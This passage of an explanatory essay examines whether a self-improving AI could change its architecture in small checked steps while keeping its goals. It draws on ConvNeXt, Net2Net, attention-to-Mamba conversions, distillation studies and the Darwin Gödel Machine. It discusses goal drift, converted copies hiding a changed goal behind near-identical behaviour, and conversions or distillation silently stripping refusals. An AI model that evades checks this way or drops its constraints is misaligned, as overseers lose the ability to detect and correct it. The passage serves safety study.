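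If a system had improved its recurrent network in this way and then tried the Transformer, its English–German score would have fallen by half a point. A greedy gate, which accepts only changes that raise the score immediately, would have kept the recurrent network. If the Transformer's advantage grows with compute in translation as it does in language modeling, that decision would have looked right in 2018 but put the system further behind as compute grew. The system might still have improved further by combining the two designs, since Chen and colleagues also built hybrids that scored higher than either.

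### From a ResNet towards a vision Transformer

Image recognition provides a more detailed record. For years the leading networks were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image to detect local patterns. Vision Transformers began to overtake them in 2020. These cut an image into patches and relate the patches through attention. One successful version, the Swin Transformer, restricts attention to small windows of the image. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) started from ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and copied the Swin Transformer's features one at a time without adding attention.

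They trained each version from scratch to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. The accuracies of the retrained ResNet-50 and the versions after it are averages over three training runs.

| Design after each change | Accuracy (%) | Operations per image (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 76.13 | 4.09 |
| Newer training methods | 78.82 | 4.09 |
| Different division of layers between stages | 79.36 | 4.53 |
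| Image cut into 4×4 patches at the input | 79.51 | 4.42 |
| Filters that handle each channel separately | **78.28** | 2.35 |
| More channels | 80.50 | 5.27 |
| Blocks that widen in the middle | 80.64 | 4.64 |
| Filters moved to the start of each block | **79.92** | 4.07 |
| 5×5 filters in place of 3×3 | 80.35 | 4.10 |
| 7×7 filters | 80.57 | 4.15 |
| Smoother activation function | 80.62 | 4.15 |
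| Fewer activation functions | 81.27 | 4.15 |
| Fewer normalisation layers | 81.41 | 4.15 |
| Layer normalisation in place of batch normalisation | 81.47 | 4.46 |
| Separate layers for reducing resolution | 81.97 | 4.49 |
| *Swin Transformer, for comparison* | 81.30 | 4.50 |

Newer training methods, which did not change the architecture, produced almost half of the total gain of 5.84 points. The changes to the architecture added the other 3.15 points, although accuracy fell clearly at two of them. Handling each channel (one of the parallel sets of features in a layer) separately lowered accuracy by 1.23 points, and the next change more than made up for this. Moving the filters lowered accuracy by 0.72 points. Larger filters brought it back to within 0.07 points of its earlier level, but it did not clearly pass that level until the network used fewer activation functions. A larger network,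 ResNet-200, lost accuracy at the same two changes and also made up the second loss only when it used fewer activation functions.

Both drops in accuracy came with a cut in computation. Separate filters reduced the operations per image by almost half, and Liu and colleagues then added channels, which used more computation than the filters had saved. Together, the two changes raised accuracy by about one point and computation by 19%. Moving the filters and enlarging them to 7×7 left accuracy almost unchanged and cut computation by 11%. With a gate that weighed accuracy against computation, the dip might therefore have been much smaller or absent.

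The last change gives stronger evidence that the steps interact. When Liu and colleagues added separate layers for reducing resolution, training failed. It worked after they also added normalisation layers wherever the resolution changed, and the result was their best design. The order of changes mattered too. Earlier researchers had found that layer normalisation worked poorly in the original ResNet, but after several of these changes it worked slightly better than the method it replaced.

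Several other steps were too small for a strict gate to confirm. For example, the switch to layer normalisation added 0.06 points. Confirming that gain would take about 50 million images, roughly 40 times the number in the training set, by the formula that gave 180,000 problems for a one-point gain. A gate that required clear evidence for every step would probably have rejected the switch.

The finished network, ConvNeXt, is still convolutional but slightly outperforms the Swin Transformer. Larger versions kept pace after training on about 14 million images, with ConvNeXt reaching 87.5% accuracy and a Swin Transformer of similar size reaching 87.3%. In image recognition, gradual changes therefore matched the performance of the new architecture without adopting its central component. A system meant to keep its goals may likewise be able to get the capability gain of a new design without switching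 to it.

Still, only the design changed step by step. Liu and colleagues trained every version from scratch, so a part-by-part check of what the networks had learned would fail here, as it does between GPT-2 and GPT-3, unless developers could carry trained weights from one version to the next.

### Was the path visible in advance?

Liu and colleagues took their changes from a design that already worked, so they had a reason to continue when accuracy fell to 78.28%. A system without such a design to copy would have had only the lower score to help it decide whether to continue.

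Liu and colleagues say that researchers had studied all of these changes separately over the previous decade but had never combined them. Suppose a system had a list of 30 such ideas, including the 12 changes of architecture in the table. There are about 86 million ways to choose 12 from 30, far too many to try. But most of the changes helped when they were made, so the system could test single changes first and test the 435 pairs only when no single change helped. Testing pairs would have been enough to overcome the loss from separate filters. Overcoming the loss from moving the filters might have required testing some of the 4,060 triples, unless the system had found another order that avoided it. This would take many tests, but it is possible as long as the right ideas are on the list.

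The objection about hindsight applies less to the Transformer's history. Bahdanau and colleagues added attention because a fixed-size summary was a bad way to store a long sentence, and it helped immediately. They were not working towards a network without recurrence, so people can evidently find useful steps without knowing what architecture those steps will lead to.

But tracing the Transformer's history backwards leaves out the alternatives. Convolutional translation was also a measured improvement in 2017, and so was the better recurrent network in 2018. Nobody could have told from their scores that the field would move on from them. Researchers could be wrong without stopping the field's progress because different groups pursued all of these designs at once, including neural systems that scored below the phrase-based one. A system that replaces itself with each accepted version follows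 only one line of designs, and a greedy gate would have made it reject several of the steps that led to the Transformer.

A system could lower its performance requirement and keep its goal check just as strict, since a version that scores three points lower is not necessarily more likely to have the wrong goal. The goal check would then have to work on unfinished designs, which may make mistakes because a component is missing rather than because the goal has changed.

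## What survives when a trained network is moved to a different architecture?

Liu and colleagues trained every new design from scratch for ConvNeXt, but engineers can also carry trained weights into a new architecture. For some changes, they can prove that the network's output stays the same. For others, they have to train the new parts to imitate the old ones and then measure how closely they match.

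### Changes that leave every output the same

A function-preserving change alters a network's architecture but keeps its output the same for every input. *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) describes two such changes. One widens a layer by copying some of its units, each of which computes one number from the layer's inputs.

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units and one output, y:

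h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂)

y = 5h₁ + 4h₂

If x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 1, then h₁ is 2, h₂ is 7 and y is 10 + 28 = 38. To widen the hidden layer, an engineer adds a third unit, h₃, with the same incoming weights as h₂. The outgoing weight of 4 is then split equally between the two copies:

y = 5h₁ + 2h₂ + 2h₃

Now h₃ is also 7, and y is 10 + 14 + 14 = 38. We don't need to test other inputs, because h₃ always equals h₂, so 2h₂ + 2h₃ always equals 4h₂.

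If training continued from here, the two copies would stay identical, because every correction would change both by the same amount. Chen and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to the copies, unless the training method already supplies randomness. With the noise, the new network computes only approximately the same function as the old one.

The other change makes a network deeper by inserting a layer that passes its input on unchanged. This works with units like those above, because applying max(0, ·) twice gives the same result as applying it once. It fails with the logistic sigmoid, which squeezes every number into the range 0 to 1, because the new layer would squeeze the numbers again.

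Chen and colleagues tried the widening method on an image-recognition network. They trained a narrow version with about 30% of the usual weights in most layers, then widened it to full size and continued training. It reached the same final accuracy as a full-size network trained from scratch, but sooner.

Gesmundo and Maile (2023), in *Composable Function-Preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures*, prove that six ways of enlarging a Transformer preserve its function exactly. Each layer of a Transformer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The attention block computes three lists of numbers for every token, called its query, key and value. It compares a token's query with the keys of the other tokens and uses the results to weight their values. Gesmundo and Maile set some of the new weights to zero so that the additions have no effect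 at first:

| What grows | New weights that start at zero |
|---|---|
| Hidden units in a feed-forward block | Those leading out of the new units |
| Number of attention heads | Those leading out of the new heads |
| Length of each head's output | Those that read the added numbers |
| Length of keys and queries | Those that compute the added part of the keys |
| Length of the list that represents each token | Those that write to or rescale the added numbers |
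| Number of layers | Those leading out of the new layer's two blocks |

Two of the expansions also need a scale correction. For instance, attention divides each comparison by the square root of the key's length, so if keys grow from 64 numbers to 256, the divisor rises from 8 to 16. Gesmundo and Maile double the existing key weights to compensate. The remaining new weights can have any values, so new units can start out different and don't need noise to separate them.

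For these expansions, a short proof that the two networks behave identically can replace the goal check. If the smaller network behaved as its designers wanted in every situation, so does the larger one, at least until training resumes. The proof is no harder for a tenfold expansion than for one extra unit. A gate that accepts only higher test scores would reject the expansion, because the two versions tie on every problem, even though the larger network has more room for later improvement.

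But the six expansions only add more of the parts a Transformer already has, so they cannot turn an LSTM into a Transformer. Chen and colleagues also tried a much more general method, in which a new network of any design learns to predict the activations of the old network's hidden layers. They found no real advantage over ordinary training and left the problem to others.

### Replacing attention

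Researchers have since had more success with a narrower version of that idea, in which the old and new designs share most of their parts. A Transformer stores a key and a value for every token it has read, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. To save memory, researchers replace attention layers with layers whose memory has a fixed size. They keep the feed-forward blocks and most of the other trained weights. They train a replacement to match the outputs of one attention layer, swap it in, measure the result and then repeat the process with another layer.

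The replacement can't usually be exact. Attention weights each earlier value vᵢ in proportion to exp(q · kᵢ), where q is the current token's query and kᵢ is the earlier token's key. Linear attention replaces this exponential with φ(q) · φ(kᵢ), where φ is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. The sum over all earlier tokens can then be rearranged:

Σ [φ(q) · φ(kᵢ)] vᵢ = φ(q) · [Σ φ(kᵢ) vᵢ]

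The sum in the brackets on the right doesn't depend on q, so the layer can keep a running total and add one term for each new token. It uses a similar running total to compute the divisor that makes the weights add up to one. But φ would have to produce an infinitely long list to reproduce the exponential exactly. Any real layer uses a finite list, so it only approximates attention.

In *Attention to Mamba*, Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this method to convert every attention layer of Pythia-1B, a Transformer language model with about a billion weights. They first trained a small network to serve as φ in each layer, with all the other weights frozen, until the new layers' outputs resembled those of the old layers.

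Moudgil and colleagues then turned each linear attention layer into a modified form of Mamba. Mamba is a state-space model, a recurrent layer that updates a fixed-size memory at each token and can let old information fade. Without fading, it performs the same calculation as linear attention. They started with no fading and made Mamba's other components pass their input through unchanged, so this step preserved the function the network computed. Finally, they trained the whole model, except its input and output embeddings, to predict the next token.

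They measured the result by perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 14 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 14 equally likely tokens.

| Version | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Original Transformer | 13.86 |
| Matching the layers, without prediction training | 25.71 |
| Prediction training, without matching | 15.74 |
| Both | 14.01 |

An attempt to distil the Transformer directly into a Mamba model gave a perplexity above 100. The successful conversion used 10 billion tokens, about 3% of the original's training data. It worked best when only a tenth of those tokens were used for matching.

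The final perplexity of 14.01 may make the conversion look more faithful than it was, because Moudgil and colleagues measured it on held-out text from the same collection they used to train the converted model. On ten other tests, the converted model did slightly better than the original on three and worse on seven. The largest loss was on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where accuracy fell from 42.07% to 32.74%. In about 80% of these passages, the missing word has already appeared, so a model that can look back at the exact words has an advantage.

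Lambada passages are short, and the memory gap is much larger for long texts. At 16,000 tokens, the original model needs 2,048 MiB for its keys and values, while the converted model uses 32 MiB at any length. Recall will probably drop more when the converted model has to compress a long document into one sixty-fourth of the space. At this length, Moudgil and colleagues report tests of speed and memory use, but not of recall.

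### How many layers can go?

Keeping some of the attention layers can avoid some of this loss. In *Distill-then-Replace*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure very close to improvement in small checked steps. They train a linear replacement for each attention layer separately, giving it the same input as the original layer and penalising differences in output. They then try each replacement in the full model, keep the one that leaves the highest validation score, and repeat with the remaining layers until the score falls below a set limit. For a model with 28 layers, this takes at most 28 + 27 + … + 1 = 406 evaluations, with no training between swaps.

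Xia and colleagues tested three language models with three kinds of linear layer on 18 tasks. In 132 of the 162 combinations, the best hybrid matched or beat the original model on test problems. Many of the best hybrids kept nearly all their attention layers, which makes this result less impressive. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, eight of the nine best hybrids had only one layer replaced.

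When Xia and colleagues accepted a loss of up to 5% on the validation problems, they could replace between 5 and 16 of one model's 28 layers, depending on the task. But on test problems, the loss exceeded 5% for seven of the 18 tasks and reached 9.6% for econometrics questions, perhaps partly because the check for accepting replacements reused the same validation problems. On the two tasks where they replaced the most layers in that model, the hybrids performed as well as the original until about 12 to 16 layers had been replaced.

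The layers also depend on one another. Xia and colleagues tried to predict which layers would be easy to replace by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the answer to a task from a layer's activations. They measured the probe's accuracy on the original layer (A_full), the accuracy of a new probe trained on the replacement (A_linear), and the accuracy of the original probe when applied to the replacement (A_cross). The predicted harm from a swap is:

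1 − (A_linear + A_cross) / (2 × A_full)

Suppose the three accuracies are 80%, 76% and 60%. The replacement still holds nearly all the information, since a new probe gets 76%, but it encodes some of it differently, so the old probe gets only 60%. The predicted harm is 1 − (76 + 60)/(80 + 80) = 0.15. The step-by-step procedure tended to replace layers with low scores early. But when Xia and colleagues used these scores to choose ten layers all at once, the hybrids did 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points worse than hybrids built one checked swap at a time. Each swap changes what the remaining layers need to do, so checking each layer by itself can miss the combined effect.

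The choice of layers also depended on the task. In the same model, the procedure chose one set of ten layers for medical questions, another for common-sense questions and a third for yes-or-no reading questions. Five layers were in all three sets, and four of those were among the network's last five.

Experiments with image recognition also suggest that later layers are easier to replace. Ren, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *From Sparsity to Simplicity*, replaced groups of attention layers in vision Transformers with either Mamba or LSTM layers. They trained only the new layers and gave each group the same amount of training. The accuracies for their largest network on ImageNet were:

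| Attention layers replaced | With Mamba (%) | With LSTM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| 1–3 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| 4–6 | 81.0 | 74.1 |
| 7–9 | 81.1 | 74.9 |
| 10–12 | 81.8 | 76.2 |
| All 12 | 79.7 | 73.8 |

Ren and colleagues attribute the pattern to sparse attention. In the later layers, each part of the image draws on only a few others, which a simpler layer can learn to copy. But replacing an early layer also disturbs every layer after it, so the table can't separate the effect of sparsity from that of depth.

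They therefore varied sparsity directly, by making a network ignore some parts of the image. The more it ignored, the smaller the gap between the original and converted networks. This is better evidence, although ignoring parts of the image also made the original less accurate and so easier to match. In a mid-sized network, keeping 70% of the parts lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 78.2% before any layer was replaced.

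In the same experiments, replacing attention layers also removed information that people can use to inspect a network part by part. Attention layers compute scores that show which parts of an image influence which others, but Mamba and LSTM layers do not. Ren and colleagues had to estimate these influences from gradients, which measure how much an output would change if an input changed slightly. A checking tool that reads attention scores would stop working on a replaced layer even if the network's accuracy stayed the same.

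### New capability comes from later training

Matching can at best reproduce what the old network already does. In *Priming*, Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026) replaced half of the attention layers in Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, with state-space layers. They matched the new layers to the old ones, then trained the whole model further, including on reasoning. The hybrid scored 3.8 percentage points higher than the original on a set of reasoning tests. The benefits of such later training can easily be mistaken for benefits of the new architecture.

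However, Chattopadhyay and colleagues also gave the unconverted Transformer the same further training. The hybrid scored within about 1% of it, so the gain came from the training rather than the conversion.

The conversion did improve efficiency. The hybrid needed about half as much memory for its context as the equivalent Transformer and generated text up to 2.3 times as fast at 128,000 tokens. On a mathematics competition, it produced correct solutions up to 1.6 times as fast. This speed could lead to greater capability later, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate many attempts, and a faster model can generate more of them on the same hardware.

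An agent that wants to keep its goals could first copy itself to a new architecture, check that the new network behaves like the old one, and only then continue learning in small checked steps. The change of architecture would then not coincide with a large gain in capability, and any later goal drift would come from training.

Existing methods don't cleanly separate converting a network from training it further. After Moudgil and colleagues matched the layers, the converted model's perplexity was still almost twice the original's, and closing most of that gap took another nine billion tokens of training. The converted model worked well only after this further training, so comparing it with the original would show the combined effects of conversion and training.

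An approximate match can also hide rare differences. Moudgil and colleagues used about four million tokens of text for validation, so a change in behavior that affects one token in a million would appear about four times and barely change the average. A copy with a different goal might show no sign of it in ordinary use, like the AI that collected too many keys. A function-preserving expansion avoids this problem because its proof covers every input.

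### Do trained constraints carry over with skills?

Developers train language models to perform tasks and to observe constraints, such as refusing dangerous requests. Converting a model to a different architecture might preserve its skills but lose its constraints. The closest evidence comes from ordinary distillation, in which a student model learns from text written by a teacher model.

In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a student model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to decide whether answering a question correctly requires recognising a real difference between demographic groups. A question about the incidence of an inherited disease may require this, but one about hiring a software engineer should not. The student learned from short explanations by DeepSeek-Chat, a more capable model, and its accuracy rose from 39.0% to about 68%.

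But the student's explanations often became more harmful. In one example, the student originally said, wrongly, that a Catholic diocese should ignore religion when hiring a director of religious education. After distillation, it gave the right answer but added that Catholics have superior moral understanding. Pan and colleagues found that the explanation was more harmful after distillation on 435 of 1,624 prompts (26.8%). The teacher's explanations showed the same kinds of harm on only 2.0% of prompts, so the student did not simply copy most of its harmful explanations from the teacher.

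These figures depend partly on the judgment of another language model. Humans reviewed a sample of the cases it flagged and found that about 85% were real. Typical toxicity was about 0.00004 on a scale from 0 to 1, both before and after distillation. In 275 of the 435 cases, distillation worsened a problem the student already had. The other 160 problems were new.

Pan and colleagues then trained the student on safer explanations for the cases they had found. Harmful changes fell from 435 to 119, with no loss of accuracy. By their description, they counted these changes on the same prompts they used for the repair, so the improvement on new prompts may be smaller. On four outside safety tests, the repaired student's toxicity fell significantly on two and did not change significantly on the other two. Its hate speech scores were mixed.

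Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) found in *aiXamine* that the method of distillation can greatly affect a model's adversarial robustness. They compared base models with versions that other developers had distilled from them. Some versions had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, and others, from the Cogito family, had learned by a method called IDA. On one base model, R1 distillation cut the robustness score from 56.9 to 2.6. IDA distillation lowered the score moderately for a Llama model and raised it for a Qwen model.

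Adversarial robustness here means answering correctly after someone has slightly altered a question to mislead the model. It doesn't measure refusal. The tasks have only two or three possible answers, so random guessing should score far above 2.6. The distilled model may often have failed to answer in the required form, which is a different fault from being easy to mislead.

Deniz and colleagues blame the R1 versions' training, in which the models imitated finished text from the teacher and were never corrected on text they produced themselves. They suggest this may have made the models too sensitive to small changes in the input. The explanation is plausible, but the two methods probably also differed in training data and purpose, and the comparison doesn't separate these causes.

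They also compared the final-layer activations of the base and distilled models on 50 altered prompts, using a measure that is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The R1 versions scored 0.09 for Llama and 0.07 for Qwen, while the IDA versions scored 0.83 and 0.53. R1 distillation left almost no similarity in the final layer even though the architecture had not changed, so the amount of architectural change can be a poor guide to how much of the old representation survives.

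Both studies show that further training can weaken a constraint while improving a skill. Because the student's architecture stayed the same throughout, they do not show whether changing it adds to the danger.

Whether a constraint survives a conversion may depend on where the network stores it. Conversions replace attention but start from the old feed-forward weights, so a constraint in the feed-forward blocks is more likely to survive. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplanted groups of weights between models with and without safety training, and found that feed-forward blocks and the middle of the network encode much of the refusal behavior. But *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) found that disabling a few attention heads could make a model much more harmful. Both findings can be true if some heads detect a dangerous request and the feed-forward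 blocks turn that signal into a refusal. A conversion could then break the refusal by damaging either part.

A brief search in October 2026 found no study that measured refusals or other safety behavior before and after a conversion of this kind, although one may exist. None of the 18 tasks that Xia and colleagues used to approve their swaps tests refusals, so they could have approved a swap that removed them. Following the comparison in *Priming*, researchers could convert a safety-trained model, give the converted and unconverted versions identical further training, and test both for refusals after the matching stage and again at the end. They could then attribute any difference between the two versions to the conversion and any shared change to the training.

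## Do AI systems that redesign AI make small changes or large ones?

People chose almost all the architecture changes described so far. AI systems now also modify AI, and the changes they keep are some evidence of whether a self-improving system would make small changes or large ones. But the size of those changes depends heavily on what the system's designers let it edit.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

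*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that rewrites its own harness, the code around its language model, but not the model's weights. It starts as a simple coding agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing files and overwriting them whole. It can edit any of its own code, including its prompts, tools and workflow, but it can't edit the tests or the procedure that decides which versions to keep and develop.

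In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. Another language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the agent's record of a failed task and proposes one general improvement, which the agent then writes into its own code. The new version tries ten tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real problems in open-source software. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and tries 50 more, and the most promising versions try 200 in total. Almost half of the new versions could no longer edit code.

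A low score does not keep a version out of the archive, though it does reduce the chance that the system will develop it further. That chance is proportional to:

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here a is the share of tasks the agent solves, and n is its number of offspring, the working versions the system has already made from it. With no offspring, an agent that solves 50% of the tasks gets a weight of 0.5, and one that solves 20% gets 0.047. Once the better agent has nine offspring, its weight falls to 0.05, so the system is about equally likely to choose either.

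After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, up from 20.0% for the original. The changes that led to this agent were small. Its file tool can now show selected lines and replace a short piece of text without overwriting the rest. The agent also makes several attempts at a task and has a language model choose the best. One edit added about 70 lines to the agent's main file to check whether a proposed fix is empty or alters only test files and, if so, make the agent try again. An engineer could review a change like that in a few minutes.

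So a large gain in capability came from small steps, but much of the capability was already in the language model. OpenHands, a harness that people had designed for the same model, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks. When Zhang and colleagues put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the harness that their system had evolved, the score rose to 59.5%. The newer model needed the better harness to do well, since it scored only 19.0% in the original one.

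The system used SWE-bench scores to choose among versions, so the winning score probably includes some luck. But the improvement carried over to Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, where the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9%, compared with 14.2% for the original agent.

### Did the system need its weaker versions?

Zhang and colleagues also ran restricted versions of the system to find out which of its features mattered:

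| Version of the system | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot, 50 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before any changes | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always develops the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Original agent writes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive: always develops the newest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The version without an archive made almost no progress, but it kept its newest agent even when that agent was worse than the one before it, so it could not undo a bad change. Its failure therefore does not show that weaker intermediate versions were necessary. The system that always develops the best agent so far is a fairer test because, like a greedy gate, it never starts from a version that scores below the current best. It achieved about two-thirds of the full system's gain on both benchmarks.

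Two of the winning agent's ancestors, at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but each had a later descendant that beat every earlier version. A greedy gate would have rejected both. However, a score based on 60 tasks has a standard error of five or six percentage points, so an agent as good as its parent could easily have scored lower by chance.

The archive may also have helped by spreading the search over many agents, several of which can try to build the same feature in different ways. Some of the ten-point advantage on SWE-bench may come from this variety rather than from passing through worse designs. The advantage is probably real. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, although Zhang and colleagues give only one score for the greedy version. Weaker versions seem to have helped this system, but it could have improved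 a good deal without them.

The archive has another advantage for goal preservation because it holds the code of every ancestor. A checker could therefore compare any version directly with the original, which is necessary to detect gradual goal drift. The system itself does not make this comparison. Zhang and colleagues watched the code changes and found no harmful behavior, but they warn that the process could amplify a fault over many generations if the benchmark leaves out safety.

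Other systems of this kind also work mainly on the code around a model. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent develops new tools for itself while it works on a task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by measuring how productive all of an agent's descendants are, which may help it identify a weak version worth keeping. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) points out that Gödel Agent, like Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications. Even a short edit to that procedure affects every later change.

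### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves existing programs. A person supplies instructions, a working program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each new version. A language model then proposes changes to some of the better programs found so far. The system runs the results through the evaluator and adds only the highest-ranked correct programs to its collection, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026).

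Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, AlphaEvolve develops many programs in parallel. It may keep several separate populations, or keep the best program of each length or level of complexity, so that a short program can survive even if a longer one scores higher. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations and the evaluator selecting which programs survive.

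The evaluator scores how well a program works, regardless of how much of its code has changed. But many of the tasks limit what a change can affect. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and the code that multiplies matrices on a chip among AlphaEvolve's applications. Matrix multiplication accounts for much of the computation in running a neural network, so faster code for it makes training cheaper. But the new code must return the same product, so AlphaEvolve could rewrite all of it without changing the network's architecture or anything the network had learned.

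Even a large edit is easy to check against a precise specification, such as the one for a sorting routine. A change to a network's architecture has no comparable specification unless it preserves the network's function.

### Architectures designed by AI

ASI-Arch does change architecture. It searches for new forms of linear attention, a substitute for standard attention that uses a fixed amount of memory (Xu, Liu et al., 2025, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*). The system proposes a design, trains and tests it, and uses its analysis of the results to propose the next one. It ran 1,773 experiments and, according to the paper, discovered 105 state-of-the-art architectures.

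The comparison with AlphaGo is hard to justify. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) describes a search with the same number of rounds and the same number of successful designs, but counts a design as successful if it beat DeltaNet, an existing form of linear attention, which is a much lower standard than beating the state of the art. In Xu and colleagues' own comparison, another existing design, Mamba2, also beats DeltaNet. More impressively, they report that their best architecture improved on DeltaNet by nearly three times as much as Mamba2 did. But the best of so many candidates probably also had some luck in the tests, so training it again and testing it on new tasks would measure the gain more fairly.

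*ASI-Evolve* also started its search from human knowledge, giving its system about 150 notes from 100 papers on linear attention, state-space models and efficient Transformers. The task was to improve linear attention, so the system had little reason to propose a design outside that family. The successful designs are therefore likely to be variations on known ideas and new combinations of them. Such designs can still be valuable, since the Transformer also combined several ideas that researchers had already tried. But the Transformer removed the recurrent memory that earlier language models depended on, while a search for better linear attention keeps that kind of memory.

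A more recent discovery shows how small such a change can be. It builds on the method that DeltaNet uses to update its memory, which is a matrix, M. For each token, DeltaNet uses the token's key, k, to predict its value, v, and then stores only the error in the prediction:

M ← M + β(v − Mk)kᵀ

Here β controls the size of the correction, and kᵀ is the key written as a row. If the same key comes up twice with a value of 5, ordinary linear attention adds 5 to its memory both times. With a key of length 1 and β set to 1, DeltaNet adds 5 the first time and nothing the second time, because it already predicts the value correctly.

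In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), a group of AI agents evaluated 63 candidates in 80 rounds and arrived at Context-First DeltaNet. This design adds a second memory to an existing one, GDN2, whose memory is a matrix. The new memory is a vector that contributes the same information whatever the current token's query. The two memories' contributions add up to a prediction of the value. The model updates the vector first to reduce the prediction error, then updates the matrix to reduce the error that remains. Suppose the value is 10, the vector contributes 4 and the matrix 3, which leaves an error of 3. If the first update raises the vector's contribution to 5, the error left for the matrix update is 2.

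The new design performed better than GDN2 and two related designs in the search, and it remained effective in models with about 1.3 billion weights. It changes the architecture, but only slightly, since most of GDN2 stays in place. If the two memories' contributions are added together, a vector set to zero would leave GDN2's calculations unchanged. Engineers could then probably add the vector to a trained network without changing its output, and train the network further to use it.

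Searches like these may favor small changes because they test many candidates at a small scale, where a design like the Transformer would show little of its advantage.

### What the laboratories' figures measure

One way Anthropic measures how much its models contribute to its own research is to give them code that trains a small AI model and have them make it run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. The average speedup rose from about 3× for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52× for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to Audience Intelligence's *The Research Loop*, which takes the figures from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

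The test measures improvement to training code, and the final speedup could have come from one large rewrite or many small edits. Forty-two successive changes that each made the code 10% faster would together make it more than 52 times as fast. The result also depends on how inefficient the original code was, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its own leading models 52 times as fast.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, this means the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work was fully autonomous, and more than 90% was either at this level or the one below it, where the AI does large parts of a task under close direction.

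To build the index, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic was therefore using its own models to judge how much they contributed. The index measures who does the work, not how large the resulting change is. Claude could lead a hundred experiments with different learning rates, all on the same architecture. If a researcher chose a completely new architecture and Claude wrote the code for it, the index might also count the coding as work that Claude led, even though a person made the large design change.

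Anthropic has also estimated how much AI speeds up its research overall. In its public risk report of August 2026, it said that AI was speeding up the work significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, it put the central estimate just below two and called a factor of two or more plausible, as Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5×, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

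A later outside assessment by METR gave a slightly higher estimate. After spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR concluded in November that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Benchmark scores gave a figure of 1.9×, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5× to 2.8×. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this figure ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4× when the data include other companies' models.

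METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Most of that assistance helps people do research rather than doing it independently. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The company's overall progress only doubled, so these impressions are a poor guide to the total effect.

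A doubling of pace could come from twice as many small improvements or from one important new design. METR may have seen evidence that would distinguish the two, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Has a leading model adopted an AI's architecture?

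The published evidence does not show whether any leading model uses a major architecture that an AI system proposed. The tests of Context-First DeltaNet used models with up to 1.3 billion weights, less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3, and success at that size does not guarantee success in a much larger model.

There is some evidence that Anthropic has not adopted an architecture designed by an AI. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view as being that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. An AI system might still have suggested an architecture that people then developed. McCandlish also said that Anthropic would not reveal exactly what is driving its faster progress, because this could help other companies speed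 up too. Many leading developers also keep their designs secret, so a company could adopt an AI's architecture without outsiders knowing.

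## What happens to a goal when the world model it was written in is replaced?

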